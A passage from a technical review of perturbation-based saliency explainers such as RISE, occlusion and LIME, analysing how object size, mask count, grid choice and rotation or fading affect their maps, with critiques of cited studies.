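| Cells add up | 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cells add up | 8 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

At a keep rate $p$ of 0.5, increasing the object's size from one cell to eight shrinks the RISE gap by a factor of 8 if the cells' contributions add up, and by a factor of 128 if the model needs every cell or if any one cell is enough. The last two cases agree only because $p$ is 0.5. With eight cells and a keep rate of 0.9, the gap is 0.048 if the model needs every cell and 0.00000001 if any cell is enough. At a keep rate of 0.1, the gaps are 0.00000009 and 0.43, respectively. A user can therefore make the same object appear in the map or vanish from it by changing only the keep rate.

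The Shapley value of each object cell is $1/k$ in every case. The object cells are interchangeable, so they get equal scores (symmetry), and the background cells never change the output, so they get zero (the dummy property). *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015) notes that the Banzhaf value also has both properties. *Explaining by Removing* points out that the Banzhaf value lacks efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the full change in output. With eight object cells and a model that needs them all, each cell has a Banzhaf value of 1/128, and the total is 0.0625 instead of 1.

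The RISE score and the Shapley value are closely related. Hatakeyama and colleagues proposed subtracting the mean output for masks that hide the cell from its RISE score, which makes the object's score $p^{k-1}$, $(1-p)^{k-1}$ or $1/k$ for the three models. Averaging any of these over all keep rates from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, $1/k$, since $\int_0^1 p^{k-1}\,dp = 1/k$. The Shapley value therefore doesn't depend on the keep rate and is the same for all three models.

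*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that occlusion misses the joint effects of several regions. This is why the occlusion column follows the same pattern as the four-cell example.

An experimenter who draws larger and larger squares for one network could therefore find that RISE scores collapse, Shapley values fall slowly and occlusion scores stay at 1, even though all three explainers are working as designed. For a network of the "any cell" type, the occlusion scores would drop to zero instead. The effect of object size depends on both the explainer and the model's response to a partly visible object, so a result about RISE and large objects is incomplete without a measurement of that response. This takes a few dozen runs of the model on images with a quarter, a half and three quarters of the object visible.

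### From cells to pixels

An object's size in pixels matters only relative to the size of a cell in RISE's mask grid. RISE shifts this grid at random, so a square object of width $w$ touches an average of $(1+w/c)^2$ cells of width $c$. Halving the cell width therefore has the same effect on this count as doubling the object's width. The standard 7 × 7 grid on a 224-pixel image has cells 32 pixels wide, so objects 16, 32 and 64 pixels wide touch an average of 2.25, 4 and 9 cells respectively.

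In his master's thesis on RISE, *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) calls the consequence "feature slicing" and demonstrates it on a photograph of several goldfish. Using the same photograph and network throughout, he drew a mesh by hand so that each fish had its own cell, then added a cell border through the highest-scoring fish. The maximum moved to a different fish. When he cut that fish too, the maximum moved back to a piece of the first one. If the classifier needs a whole fish, the formula implies that one cut lowers the gap from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, a factor of eight at his keep rate of $p = 0.125$.

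Objects much smaller than a cell have the opposite problem, because the map spreads their importance well beyond their edges. In a grid with hard edges, a pixel at horizontal distance $d_x$ and vertical distance $d_y$ from a dot lies in the same cell as the dot with probability $(1-d_x/c)(1-d_y/c)$, as long as both distances are below $c$. If a model outputs 1 when the dot is visible and 0 otherwise, the pixel's score exceeds the background by $1-p$ times that probability. The map therefore shows a pyramid 64 pixels wide, whatever the size of the dot. If the dot is the centre of a shape 8 pixels across, only about 5.5% of the importance above the background level falls inside the shape, even with an unlimited number of masks. The smoothing of real RISE masks spreads the pyramid further. This fits the explanation Hesse and colleagues gave in 2023 for why RISE missed small bird parts.

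Occlusion has a similar limit. Suppose the patch is $a$ wide, the object is $w$ wide, and each score is stored at the centre of its patch. If the model requires the whole object, any overlap lowers the output, and the marked region is $a+w$ wide. If any part of the object is enough, the patch must cover all of it to lower the output, and the marked region is $a-w$ wide. For a 16-pixel object and a 64-pixel patch, these widths are 80 and 48 pixels. In the second case, an object wider than the patch is not marked.

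Petsiuk and colleagues argued in 2018 that RISE is less sensitive to object size than methods with one fixed patch, because its random masks leave visible regions of many shapes. The derivation partly supports this, since RISE always leaves a gap above zero, but the gap can be very small. They compared the methods by deletion score, which is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed, starting with the highest-scoring. Lower is better. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE scored 0.108 and the sliding window 0.142. These results don't settle the point, because the only window tested was 64 pixels wide, and another width might have done better or worse. Petsiuk and colleagues also reported that RISE maps are sometimes noisy, especially when the objects in a picture differ in size.

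LIME's limit on the number of superpixels in an explanation also interacts with object size. If the user sets the limit to 10 and the segmentation cuts a large animal into 15 superpixels, at least five of them will score zero.

### When the object disappears into the noise

The gaps above assume all possible masks. With $N$ random masks, RISE estimates the gap between an object cell $i$ and a background cell $b$ as

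$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x\odot m_n)\,\big(m_n(i)-m_n(b)\big).$$

Only masks that keep exactly one of the two cells contribute. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true gap $\Delta$, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f^2\,(m(i)-m(b))^2\big]}{p^2}-\Delta^2}.$$

If the model needs every cell, the first term under the root is $p^{k-2}(1-p)$. This term equals 1 for $k=1$ and $p=0.5$. With 1,000 masks, the standard error is then $\sqrt{0.75/1000}=0.027$, far below the gap of 0.5. The table gives the other cases and the number of masks that would make the gap three times its standard error.

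| Model's response | $k$ | Gap | SE, $N=1{,}000$ | Gap ÷ SE | Masks for a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models | 1 | 0.5 | 0.027 | 18 | 27 |
| Needs every cell | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.011 | 5.7 | 279 |
| Needs every cell | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.0028 | 1.4 | 4,600 |
| Any cell is enough | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.043 | 1.4 | 4,300 |
| Any cell is enough | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 1,200,000 |
| Cells add up | 4 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 5.1 | 351 |
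| Cells add up | 8 | 0.0625 | 0.024 | 2.6 | 1,290 |

At eight cells, the object is hard to find in the first model's map and invisible in the second's, for different reasons. If the model needs every cell, only about 4 of the 1,000 masks show all eight, and the map is the sum of those 4 masks. Any background cell visible in all of them ties with the object. On a 7 × 7 grid, about 6 of the 41 background cells tie on average, and one map in 50 is blank because no mask shows the whole object.

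If any cell is enough, the model returns 1 for nearly every mask, so each cell's score mostly reflects how often the random generator kept it. Dividing by the actual number of masks that keep each cell, instead of the expected number $pN$, removes this random variation and cuts the standard error from 0.045 to 0.0028, which brings the ratio of gap to standard error back to 1.4. A lower keep rate raises the ratio more. At $p=0.1$, with the original formula and the same 1,000 masks, the gap is 0.43 and the standard error is 0.12, a ratio of 3.7.

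A finer grid worsens the map of a small object for the same reason that enlarging an object does, which is that the object covers more cells. Ignoring mask shifts, an object that fills one cell of a 7 × 7 grid fills 16 cells of a 28 × 28 grid. If the model needs all 16, the chance that a mask shows the whole object is 1 in 65,536 at $p=0.5$, so a set of 1,000 masks will almost certainly include none that do.

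These ratios compare two individual cells. People look at whole regions, and averaging over a region suppresses some of the noise, so an object may be recognisable at a ratio of 1 or 2. But a real network's outputs also vary with the background, which adds noise that the three models lack.

### How many masks are enough in practice?

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, tested whether repeated runs of RISE produce the same map. They used RISE to explain a ResNet-50's top prediction for each of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. They kept the standard 7 × 7 grid and keep rate of 0.5 but used up to 32,768 masks, about four times the usual number for that network. They ran RISE three times on each photograph with independent masks and measured the Euclidean (L2) distance between the resulting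 maps. They counted a photograph as converged if the largest of the three distances was below 2,000, and 389 photographs met this criterion.

The figure depends heavily on the threshold. Brunke and colleagues set it at 2,000 because the histogram of distances for 1,000 photographs peaked there, and they confirmed by eye that maps less than 2,000 apart looked alike. A threshold at the peak of a distribution will usually leave a large share of the cases above it. The scale is also unclear. Two maps of 224 × 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1 can be at most 224 apart, so either the maps or the distance must have had other units. The result is good evidence that many RISE maps still change from run to run after 32,768 masks, but it doesn't reliably show how much they change.

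One of the photographs that failed shows several goldfish. Its maps never came near the threshold at a keep rate of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. At 0.1 they converged, but only as the number of masks approached the maximum. As a possible explanation, Brunke and colleagues suggest that with half the picture visible at least one fish nearly always remains in view, so every masked image gets a high score. This is the "any cell is enough" model, for which the calculation above predicts the same remedy, a lower keep rate. They did not test the explanation on pictures with a controlled number of fish, which would be easy with an artificial data set.

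They also varied the grid, from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 in one test and from 5 × 5 to 11 × 11 in another. Finer grids gave maps with more distinct peaks on the individual dogs in a picture. As the grid got finer, the distance between runs grew for a photograph of Yorkshire terriers but shrank for one of pugs. They found no sign of a link between the best grid and object size. In the derivation, the effect of size depends on the model's response, which they did not measure, so this result does not contradict the derivation.

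Other evidence makes RISE look far more stable. Petsiuk and colleagues reported in 2018 that the map's highest point fell inside a human-drawn box around the object 87.33% of the time for one network, with a standard deviation of only 0.49 percentage points over three runs. However, an average over thousands of pictures can be steady even when individual maps vary, and a user usually looks at a single map. Sakowicz compared individual maps between runs on 50,000 photographs and found a mean structural similarity of 0.9996, using the same grid, keep rate and type of network as Brunke and colleagues but only 8,000 masks.

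The choice of measure probably accounts for much of this conflict. Structural similarity includes constants that pull the result towards 1 when both maps have little contrast, as RISE maps often do before their colour range is stretched. In another of Sakowicz's tests, with 50,000 masks and a keep rate of 0.05, one set of maps had a similarity of 0.999 by structural similarity, 0.994 by the rank order of the pixels, and 0.88 by a measure based on local edges. Reports of convergence are therefore hard to interpret unless they state the criterion used.

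More recently, *GeoXplain* (2026) applied RISE to weather models and used ordinary correlation to compare maps from independent sets of masks. The mean correlation rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. The paper also reports a "self-correlation" that reached 1.00, but comparing the final map with itself would give the same value, so the first measure is the one to trust. If the noise variance falls as $1/N$, the correlation between two independent maps should be $N/(N+N_0)$, where $N_0$ is the number of masks at which noise and signal are equally strong. The value of 0.68 at 1,024 masks implies $N_0\approx 480$, which correctly predicts the 0.06 at 32 masks. By the same formula, reaching 0.9 would take about 4,300 masks. The test covered nine case variants, and $N_0$ will differ between models and inputs, but two runs on one's own data are enough to estimate it.

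Sampling noise also affects comparisons between explainers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE, with 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid, as a neutral control for white-box methods. If a white-box method outperforms RISE, the study attributes the advantage to how well that method fits the network's structure. Too few masks, or cells too large for a small defect, could produce the same advantage. Ruling that out would require showing that the RISE scores stay the same with more masks and with other grids.

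### Coarse grids, fine grids and polygons

In his thesis, Sakowicz aimed to make RISE's maps sharper. In his experience, maps from grids coarser than about 6 × 6 settled quickly, often within 300 masks, but were blurred. Grids finer than 12 × 12 gave noisy maps unless he used more than 10,000 masks. His method, VRISE, replaces the square cells with irregular polygons. It scatters seed points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest one, forming a Voronoi mesh. VRISE uses many different meshes instead of RISE's random shifts, and he needed at least 100 meshes per map to match RISE's quality.

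He compared the two methods on 200 ImageNet photographs with 4,000 masks and equally strong smoothing. The table shows the results for a keep rate of 0.5. "Pointing" is the share of maps whose highest-valued pixel lies inside a human-drawn box around the object.

| Cells | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, VRISE | Pointing, RISE | Pointing, VRISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.126 | 0.109 | 71% | 76% |
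| 25 | 0.110 | 0.101 | 79% | 81% |
| 49 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 85% | 81% |
| 81 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 86% | 84% |

The polygons lowered the deletion score at every cell size, most with large cells. They improved pointing accuracy with 16 or 25 cells but reduced it with 49 or 81. For plain RISE, increasing the number of cells from 16 to 81 improved both scores by more than the polygons did at any cell size. At a keep rate of 0.25, RISE's pointing accuracy was higher still, rising from 77% to 90%.

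On all 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, with 49 cells and ResNet50, VRISE improved deletion from plain RISE's 0.0988 to 0.0917. It also improved insertion, the reverse test in which pixels return to a blurred image and higher is better, from 0.658 to 0.666. Pointing accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.0%. The pattern was the same with VGG16. Pointing measures agreement with a person's box and deletion agreement with the network, so the two results are compatible if the network uses something outside the box, though nothing in the thesis shows that it does. Sakowicz's insertion scores for plain RISE were well below those in the original paper (0.658 against 0.727), and he could not find the reason, so comparing his own two methods with each other is safer than comparing either with outside figures.

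The same experiment provides some evidence on object size. In photographs with a single object, the box covered 49% of the picture on average, and RISE's highest pixel fell inside it 89% of the time. In photographs with five or more objects of the same class, each box covered 8%, and the highest pixel fell inside one of them 76% of the time. Together the boxes covered 42% of the picture, so the lower chance of hitting a box at random explains little of the decline. But the number of objects changed along with their size, and only an artificial image could vary one without the other.

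RISE smooths its masks by enlarging a small grid, so the amount of blur depends on the size of the cells. VRISE lets the user set the blur separately, and in a search over 2,352 settings Sakowicz found that blur affected quality much more than the use of polygons did. Weaker blur than RISE's default usually gave better scores, although no blur at all was worse. The search used only two photographs, and he warned that they had proved unrepresentative in places. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) similarly reports that these two choices matter more than which perturbation method the user picks. Like VRISE, it replaces RISE's enlargement step with a Gaussian filter, which works with superpixels as well as with a grid.

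Blurring a mask's edges matters because the model can still use dimmed pixels. In the thesis's quick test on 50 photographs, 40% of the original brightness was enough for the model to rank the correct class first again in 90% of cases. A mask with a nominal keep rate of 0.5 and wide, soft edges may therefore leave well over half the picture usable. This acts like a higher $p$ in the formulas, which helps if the model needs the whole object and hurts if any part is enough.

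Very coarse grids also produce some masks that hide everything, which wastes those runs of the model. With 9 cells and a keep rate of 0.1, the probability of such a mask is $0.9^9$, or 39%. Sakowicz's version replaces these masks, and its maps converged about 2.5% faster on average with 16 cells and a keep rate of 0.125. The problem almost never occurs at the standard settings.

He also describes "saliency misattribution", in which an irrelevant cell gains importance because it is often visible alongside a relevant one, and he expects it to fade with more masks. More masks do reduce the effect of chance pairings, but they don't reduce the positive score that plain RISE gives every irrelevant cell.

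### Small shapes on crowded drawings

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues built a data set that is well suited to testing small objects (*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, May 2026). They placed filled and hollow circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, rotation, position and scale, and some are very small. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test images use backgrounds absent from the training set. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy, so Domeniconi and colleagues take the shape's pixels as the ground truth.

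That is reasonable for the filled shapes. It is less certain for the hollow ones. A hollow circle and a filled circle belong to different classes, and the background visible through the middle distinguishes them, so an explainer that marks the middle might be right.

They ran ten explainers on these images. Five were class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. Three were other white-box methods: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input. The only model-agnostic ones were LIME and KernelSHAP. They did not test RISE or occlusion. They wanted to find out which automatic quality scores agree with the ground truth, so they published correlations between scores, without a separate figure for each explainer on the small shapes. The paper's scores for LIME (0.14 to 0.26) and KernelSHAP (0.18 to 0.25) come from ImageNet photographs and a composite measure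 that uses no ground truth.

Model-agnostic explainers cannot use the paper's remedy for blurred maps either, because they have no access to the network's layers. The remedy multiplies activation maps from several layers, which keeps fine detail from early layers only where deeper layers are also active. The deep maps are coarse like a RISE grid, often 7 × 7 or 14 × 14, but the network's architecture fixes their resolution, whereas a RISE user can choose the grid size.

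RISE and occlusion should score low on the smallest shapes in these images for a purely geometric reason. Domeniconi and colleagues measure agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps that are proportional to each other and 0 for maps that share no pixels. A uniform blob that completely covers a filled shape scores $\sqrt{A/B}$, where $A$ is the area of the shape and $B$ the area of the blob. A square blob 64 pixels wide therefore scores 1 on a square of the same width, 0.25 on a 16-pixel square and 0.125 on an 8-pixel square, even though it is centred correctly each time.

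## Do the maps keep pace when a shape is rotated, faded or turned into another?

An explainer that produces a good map for a picture of a triangle should still produce one when the triangle is rotated a few degrees or loses some contrast. Researchers test this by changing a shape in small steps and checking whether the saliency map changes with it. The test doesn't need a ground-truth map, which is useful because several different maps could be correct even for a plain triangle.

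### The figure, its outline or its corners

An equilateral triangle and a circle with the same area and centre share 82% of their area. They differ only in the triangle's three tips, which stick out of the circle, and in three slivers of the circle that extend past the triangle's sides. For a network that separates triangles from circles, a map for "triangle" might therefore mark only the corners. Or it might mark the outline, if the network relies on the edge, or the whole figure, because without the figure there is nothing to classify.

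The choice greatly affects an explainer's score. In the table below, each map spreads its importance evenly over one of these regions. The outline is a band along the inside of the edge, with a width one fifteenth of the triangle's height. The corners are three small triangles with sides a quarter as long as the original's. The first number in each cell is the share of importance inside the ground truth, and the second is the sum of pixelwise minima.

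| Map marks | Ground truth: whole figure | Ground truth: outline | Ground truth: corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole figure | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.19 / 0.19 |
| Outline | 1.00 / 0.36 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.41 |
| Corners | 1.00 / 0.19 | 0.78 / 0.41 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

When the whole figure is the ground truth, every map has a share of 1. The sum of minima for the corner map is only 0.19, even if the network uses only the corners.

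*Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks with a Synthetic Dataset* (Tjoa and Guan, 2020) uses images of nine kinds of artificial "cell", such as a plain disc, a disc with a bar across it and a disc with three tails, plus a tenth class of empty images. The ground-truth maps assign 0.9 to the feature that distinguishes a class, such as the bar, 0.4 to the rest of the cell and 0 to the background. Tjoa and Guan admit that there may be no unique way to draw such a map.

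Tjoa and Guan tested eight explainers, all white-box methods, so their results are not direct evidence about RISE or LIME. Most explainers marked the edges and left the inside of the cell blank. They lost many points for this because the ground truth counted the inside as relevant. But the networks, which were 95% to 99% accurate, may not have used the inside at all. Tjoa and Guan conclude that users need to know whether an object's location counts as part of the explanation.

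The correct region also depends on which other classes the network could choose. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of fur texture, which may explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat". For a network with only two classes, "why triangle?" and "why triangle rather than circle?" have the same answer, because the two probabilities sum to 1. Adding squares as a third class could change the map, because a corner would rule out circles but not squares.

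An experimenter can find out which parts of a triangle a particular network uses by running it on triangles with the tips cut off, hollow triangles, and three tips alone. If cutting off the tips changes the network's answer to "circle" but hollowing out the triangle doesn't, the corners are the better ground truth.

### Three series of shapes

In *Beyond the Veil of Similarity*, Huang, Mezzi and colleagues (2024) tested saliency maps without a ground truth, by checking for a property they call semantic continuity, which means that the more a picture differs from a reference picture, the more its saliency map should differ from the reference map. Their convolutional network had two hidden layers and reached 100% test accuracy on the circles and triangles of the Simple Geometric Shapes set. They produced maps for the rotation, fading and circle-to-triangle series described earlier.

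Huang and colleagues tested RISE, LIME and, as a white-box comparison, Grad-CAM. They measured the distance between each picture's map and the reference map using the mean squared deviation, which averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels, and the earth mover's distance. They then calculated how well these distances correlated with the change in the picture.

One of their coefficients, Kendall's, measures how often, across all pairs of pictures, the one further along the series also has the more distant map. It is 1 if this holds for every pair, −1 if it holds for none, and close to 0 if the order is random. The table shows the Kendall correlations for mean squared deviation.

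| Series | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, first 30 degrees | 0.833 | No change in the maps | 0.967 |
| Falling contrast | 0.887 | 0.580 | 0.999 |
| Circle to triangle | 0.947 | 0.633 | 0.586 |

The rotation figures cover only the first 30 degrees because a turning triangle eventually comes to resemble its starting position again. As it does, a correct map should also move back towards the reference, which would lower its correlation with the angle. An equilateral triangle repeats every 120 degrees, the full span of the series, and not after 60 degrees as Huang and colleagues state. At 60 degrees it is upside down and overlaps least with its starting position.

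When a triangle turns about its centre, its overlap with the reference is 73% at 30 degrees and 67% at 60. The triangle therefore keeps moving away from the reference until 60 degrees, whereas Huang and colleagues assumed that it did so only until 30 and was back at the reference by 60. Since 80% of the change happens in the first 30 degrees, using the shorter range loses little. The mistake matters more for interpreting Grad-CAM, whose distances rose and fell in a pattern that they took as a match for the return at 60 degrees. If Grad-CAM's maps really did return to the reference at 60 degrees, they failed to distinguish an upright triangle from an inverted one.

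The gap between RISE and Grad-CAM on rotation is smaller than it looks. All the Kendall values reported for this series are multiples of 1/120, which fits a sample of 16 pictures, one for every two degrees. If that was the sample, RISE ordered 110 of the 120 pairs of pictures correctly and Grad-CAM ordered 118.

Grad-CAM did worst in the change from circle to triangle, partly because its first few maps were empty. Grad-CAM discards negative evidence, so if the maps explained the class "triangle", an empty map for a circle might well be right. The empty maps still lower the correlation, because the distance between identical maps doesn't grow as the shape changes.

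The distance measure also affects the results. With the earth mover's distance, the Kendall correlation for RISE on rotation falls from 0.833 to 0.383, and two other correlation coefficients are not significant. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they calculated this distance. If the calculation compared only how many pixels had each value and ignored where they were, a map that turned exactly with the triangle would appear unchanged. They cite a 2020 master's thesis in which Hedström concluded that the choice of image change and distance measure can easily bias continuity tests towards a desired result.

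### Faces that gain glasses

For shapes, Huang and colleagues assumed that the network's output changed steadily along each series. They dropped this assumption in a second experiment, from 2024, where they compared changes in the map with changes in the model's confidence rather than with changes in the picture.

They trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 generated faces, half with glasses and half without, and it classified all 100 test faces correctly. They then used generative models to add glasses to 48 faces without them, in 20 steps each, which made 1,008 pictures in all. They report detailed results for four series, one for each combination of correct label and network answer. In two, the face gained proper glasses, which the network recognised in one series and missed in the other. In the other two, the final face had frames without lenses, which counted as "no glasses". The network wrongly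 labelled one of these faces "glasses" and correctly labelled the other "no glasses".

The table gives the Kendall correlations with the change in confidence, again for mean squared deviation. "None" means the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Series | RISE | LIME | KernelSHAP | Grad-CAM (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, recognised | **0.863** | 0.599 | 0.758 | 0.795 |
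| Glasses, missed | 0.863 | 0.421 | **0.884** | 0.795 |
| No lenses, called "glasses" | 0.779 | None | None | **0.923** |
| No lenses, rejected | None | 0.617 | 0.695 | **0.847** |

RISE came first in one series and last in another. KernelSHAP had the best score where the network missed the glasses but no significant correlation where the network wrongly reported them. Even within a single series, the result depends on the distance measure. Grad-CAM overtakes RISE in the first row when the earth mover's distance replaces mean squared deviation. In their overall rankings, Huang and colleagues put LIME last both by the statistics and by eye, but they ordered the other three as Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP and RISE by the statistics and as KernelSHAP, RISE and Grad-CAM by eye.

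Part of this instability probably comes from stretches in which the network's confidence hardly changed. In the series where it wrongly detected glasses, its confidence levelled off, and the map distances then fluctuated although the maps still looked alike. When confidence is flat, small random differences decide the order of the pictures, and a rank correlation weights them the same as large ones. In the series where the network rejected the frames, its confidence stayed low and stable, and the RISE maps looked random, as sampling noise would make them if the output was near zero for almost every mask.

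Four faces are also too few to rank four explainers. The 20 steps in a series are nearly identical versions of one face, so they don't provide 20 independent tests. The shape experiment has the same weakness because its whole rotation series uses a single triangle. Huang and colleagues didn't tune LIME, and they note that other settings might improve its results.

### A copy of the picture would pass

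A useless "explainer" that ignores the network and returns the picture itself as the saliency map would beat RISE, LIME and Grad-CAM in both the fading and rotation series. As a triangle fades, the squared difference between its map and the original map grows at every step, so the Kendall correlation is exactly 1. The correlation is also 1 for the first 30 degrees of rotation. An edge detector, which also ignores the network, would do well for similar reasons.

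A correct explainer can do worse than the copy. Suppose that a model outputs 1 when a triangle's contrast is above some threshold and 0 when it is below, and that the triangle fades past the threshold halfway through a series of 100 pictures. Occlusion with a patch over the triangle gives a score of 1 in the first 50 pictures and 0 in the other 50. This describes the model exactly, but because the map changes only once, its Kendall coefficient is 0.71 in the usual version, which allows for ties. The assumption that the output changes steadily therefore matters, and perfect test accuracy doesn't establish it, because a network can classify every test picture correctly and still switch abruptly from one class to the other.

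Comparing the maps with the model's confidence, as in the face experiment, avoids penalizing a correct map for staying the same when the output does. It doesn't detect the copy, because the copy's distance from the reference can grow with the confidence when both depend on the appearance of the glasses. A map could also change every time the confidence does and still mark the wrong part of the face.

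Recent reviews and experiments treat continuity and correctness as separate properties. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) defines continuity as the requirement that similar inputs receive similar explanations. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) scores continuity separately from faithfulness, which it measures by removing pixels, most important first, and tracking the prediction.

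*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) reports that heatmaps for medical images fluctuated when the X-ray dose or image rotation changed, though the model's accuracy stayed stable. The model's output for single images can change a lot even when its accuracy is stable. After a rotation, the experimenter has to rotate the new map back before comparing it with the old one, or even a perfect explainer will look inconsistent.

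### Does the map turn with the triangle?

Rotation permits a stricter test than steady change. If the model gives the same output for a picture and its rotated version, the map of the rotated picture should be the original map, rotated by the same angle. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, call this property equivariance. Their score averages the similarity of the two maps over a set $G$ of transformations,

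$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\cos\big(e(gx),\,g\,e(x)\big),$$

where $e(x)$ is the map for picture $x$, $g$ is a rotation or shift, and the cosine is 1 if the maps are proportional to each other.

For perturbation methods, they prove that the score is perfect if three conditions hold. The model's output must not change under the transformation. The transformation must also leave the fill image unchanged, which is always the case with a single fill colour. Finally, it must only move pixels, without mixing their values. Quarter turns meet this last condition, but a two-degree turn does not, because the software has to interpolate between pixels. In the 2023 experiments, methods with a random fill value, including a perturbation method called Feature Permutation, failed to rotate or shift their maps correctly. Scores also fell substantially when the model was only approximately invariant.

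The same reasoning applies to RISE. Turning a random square grid by 90 degrees gives another equally likely grid, so with all possible masks and a uniform fill, the RISE map for a rotation-invariant model turns with the picture. Using a finite set of masks adds noise. At small angles, the square cells no longer line up with the turned picture, so the map may change in other ways even if the model's output stays the same.

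An equilateral triangle also allows a check on a single map. Rotating the triangle by 120 degrees moves each corner onto the next without changing the picture, so if the model is invariant to rotation, all three corners should receive the same score. Unequal scores would mean that either the explainer or the model depends on direction. Huang and colleagues used an ordinary convolutional network, which isn't guaranteed to be invariant to rotation, so the experimenter would first have to check its output for rotated triangles.

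This test doesn't settle correctness either. A copy of the picture turns exactly with the picture and gets a perfect score.

### What LIME does with a shape detector

LIME's maps did not change at all when the triangle turned, and a theoretical result suggests why LIME is prone to such behaviour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out its scores for a model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape $S$ is brighter than a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise:

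$$f(x)=\prod_{u\in S}\mathbf{1}[x_u>\tau].$$

Suppose that the shape touches $p$ superpixels and that hidden superpixels turn black. Hiding any one of the $p$ then changes the output to 0, as in the earlier model that needs every cell. In the version they analyse, LIME keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2. When all samples also have nearly equal weight, its scores are the Banzhaf values, so each superpixel $j$ that the shape touches scores

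$$\beta_j=\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}.$$

Superpixels that the shape doesn't touch score 0, so LIME finds the right region. But the scores depend only on how many superpixels the shape touches, not on how much of the shape each one contains. A superpixel that contains a whole triangle scores 1, but if a single pixel of one tip crosses into a neighbouring superpixel, both score 0.5.

With a fixed segmentation, the scores would therefore stay the same as the triangle turned, then jump when a tip crossed a border. LIME normally segments each picture afresh, and superpixels that followed the triangle's edge would turn with it. The maps in the 2024 study didn't change, which suggests that the segmentation didn't follow the edge. It may have put the whole small picture into one superpixel, though the study doesn't report the superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui had to change a segmentation setting for their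 own 32 × 32 pixel pictures.

As a shape fades, the detector's output likewise stays at 1 until the shape's brightness falls to the threshold, and all of LIME's scores then drop to 0. A map that changed only once, about a fifth of the way from either end of the contrast series, would have a Kendall correlation of about 0.58 and a Pearson correlation of about 0.71. LIME's figures in the 2024 study were 0.580 and 0.709. Other patterns could give similar numbers, but the match suggests that LIME scored low more because its maps were coarse and abrupt than because they moved in the wrong direction. The match doesn't show whether the network's output also changed abruptly.

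The formula assumes many samples, no regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients that LIME's standard software applies), no limit on the number of superpixels in the explanation, and a kernel so wide that all samples count about equally. The general guarantee is extremely weak because the number of samples it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential alone is about $6\times10^{27}$.

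In practice, LIME needed far fewer samples. In 2021, Garreau and Mardaoui ran it five times on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 samples and the default regularisation, and the scores came close to $1/2^{p-1}$. However, their detector is much simpler than a trained network. It recognises one shape in one position, so it would fail to detect the same triangle after a small rotation. The formula describes how LIME divides credit within each picture, not how a real network responds to the whole series.

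### When does RISE have to change smoothly?

For RISE, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, a paper first released in 2022, proved that a smooth model guarantees smooth maps. A model is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. If this holds for all inputs within a certain distance of each other, the RISE maps $S(x)$ and $S(x')$ of two such inputs satisfy

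$$\lVert S(x)-S(x')\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, or pixels if each pixel has its own score.

The proof applies the same mask to both pictures. Masking can't increase the distance between them, so the two outputs differ by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$ for every mask. The same limit holds for the average over masks, which bounds the change at each pixel. Combining $d$ pixels multiplies this bound by $\sqrt{d}$.

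This argument requires the model to be smooth on masked pictures as well as ordinary ones, and the average to be taken exactly over all masks. If RISE draws new random masks each time, it can return two different maps for the same picture, although the bound allows no difference. Using one set of masks for the whole series avoids this problem, because the comparison in the proof then also holds for a finite set. A rotation or contrast experiment with RISE should therefore use the same masks throughout, and the whole series should be repeated with several sets to see how much the result depends on them.

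The threshold detector fails the theorem's condition because its output jumps from 1 to 0 for an arbitrarily small change in brightness, so no finite $L$ exists near the threshold. A trained network may be smooth but still steep enough for $L$ to be very large. For pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is 64, which loosens the bound further. Even a tight bound would limit only how far a map can move at each step. It wouldn't guarantee that the distances from the reference grow in the right order, which is what Kendall's coefficient measures.

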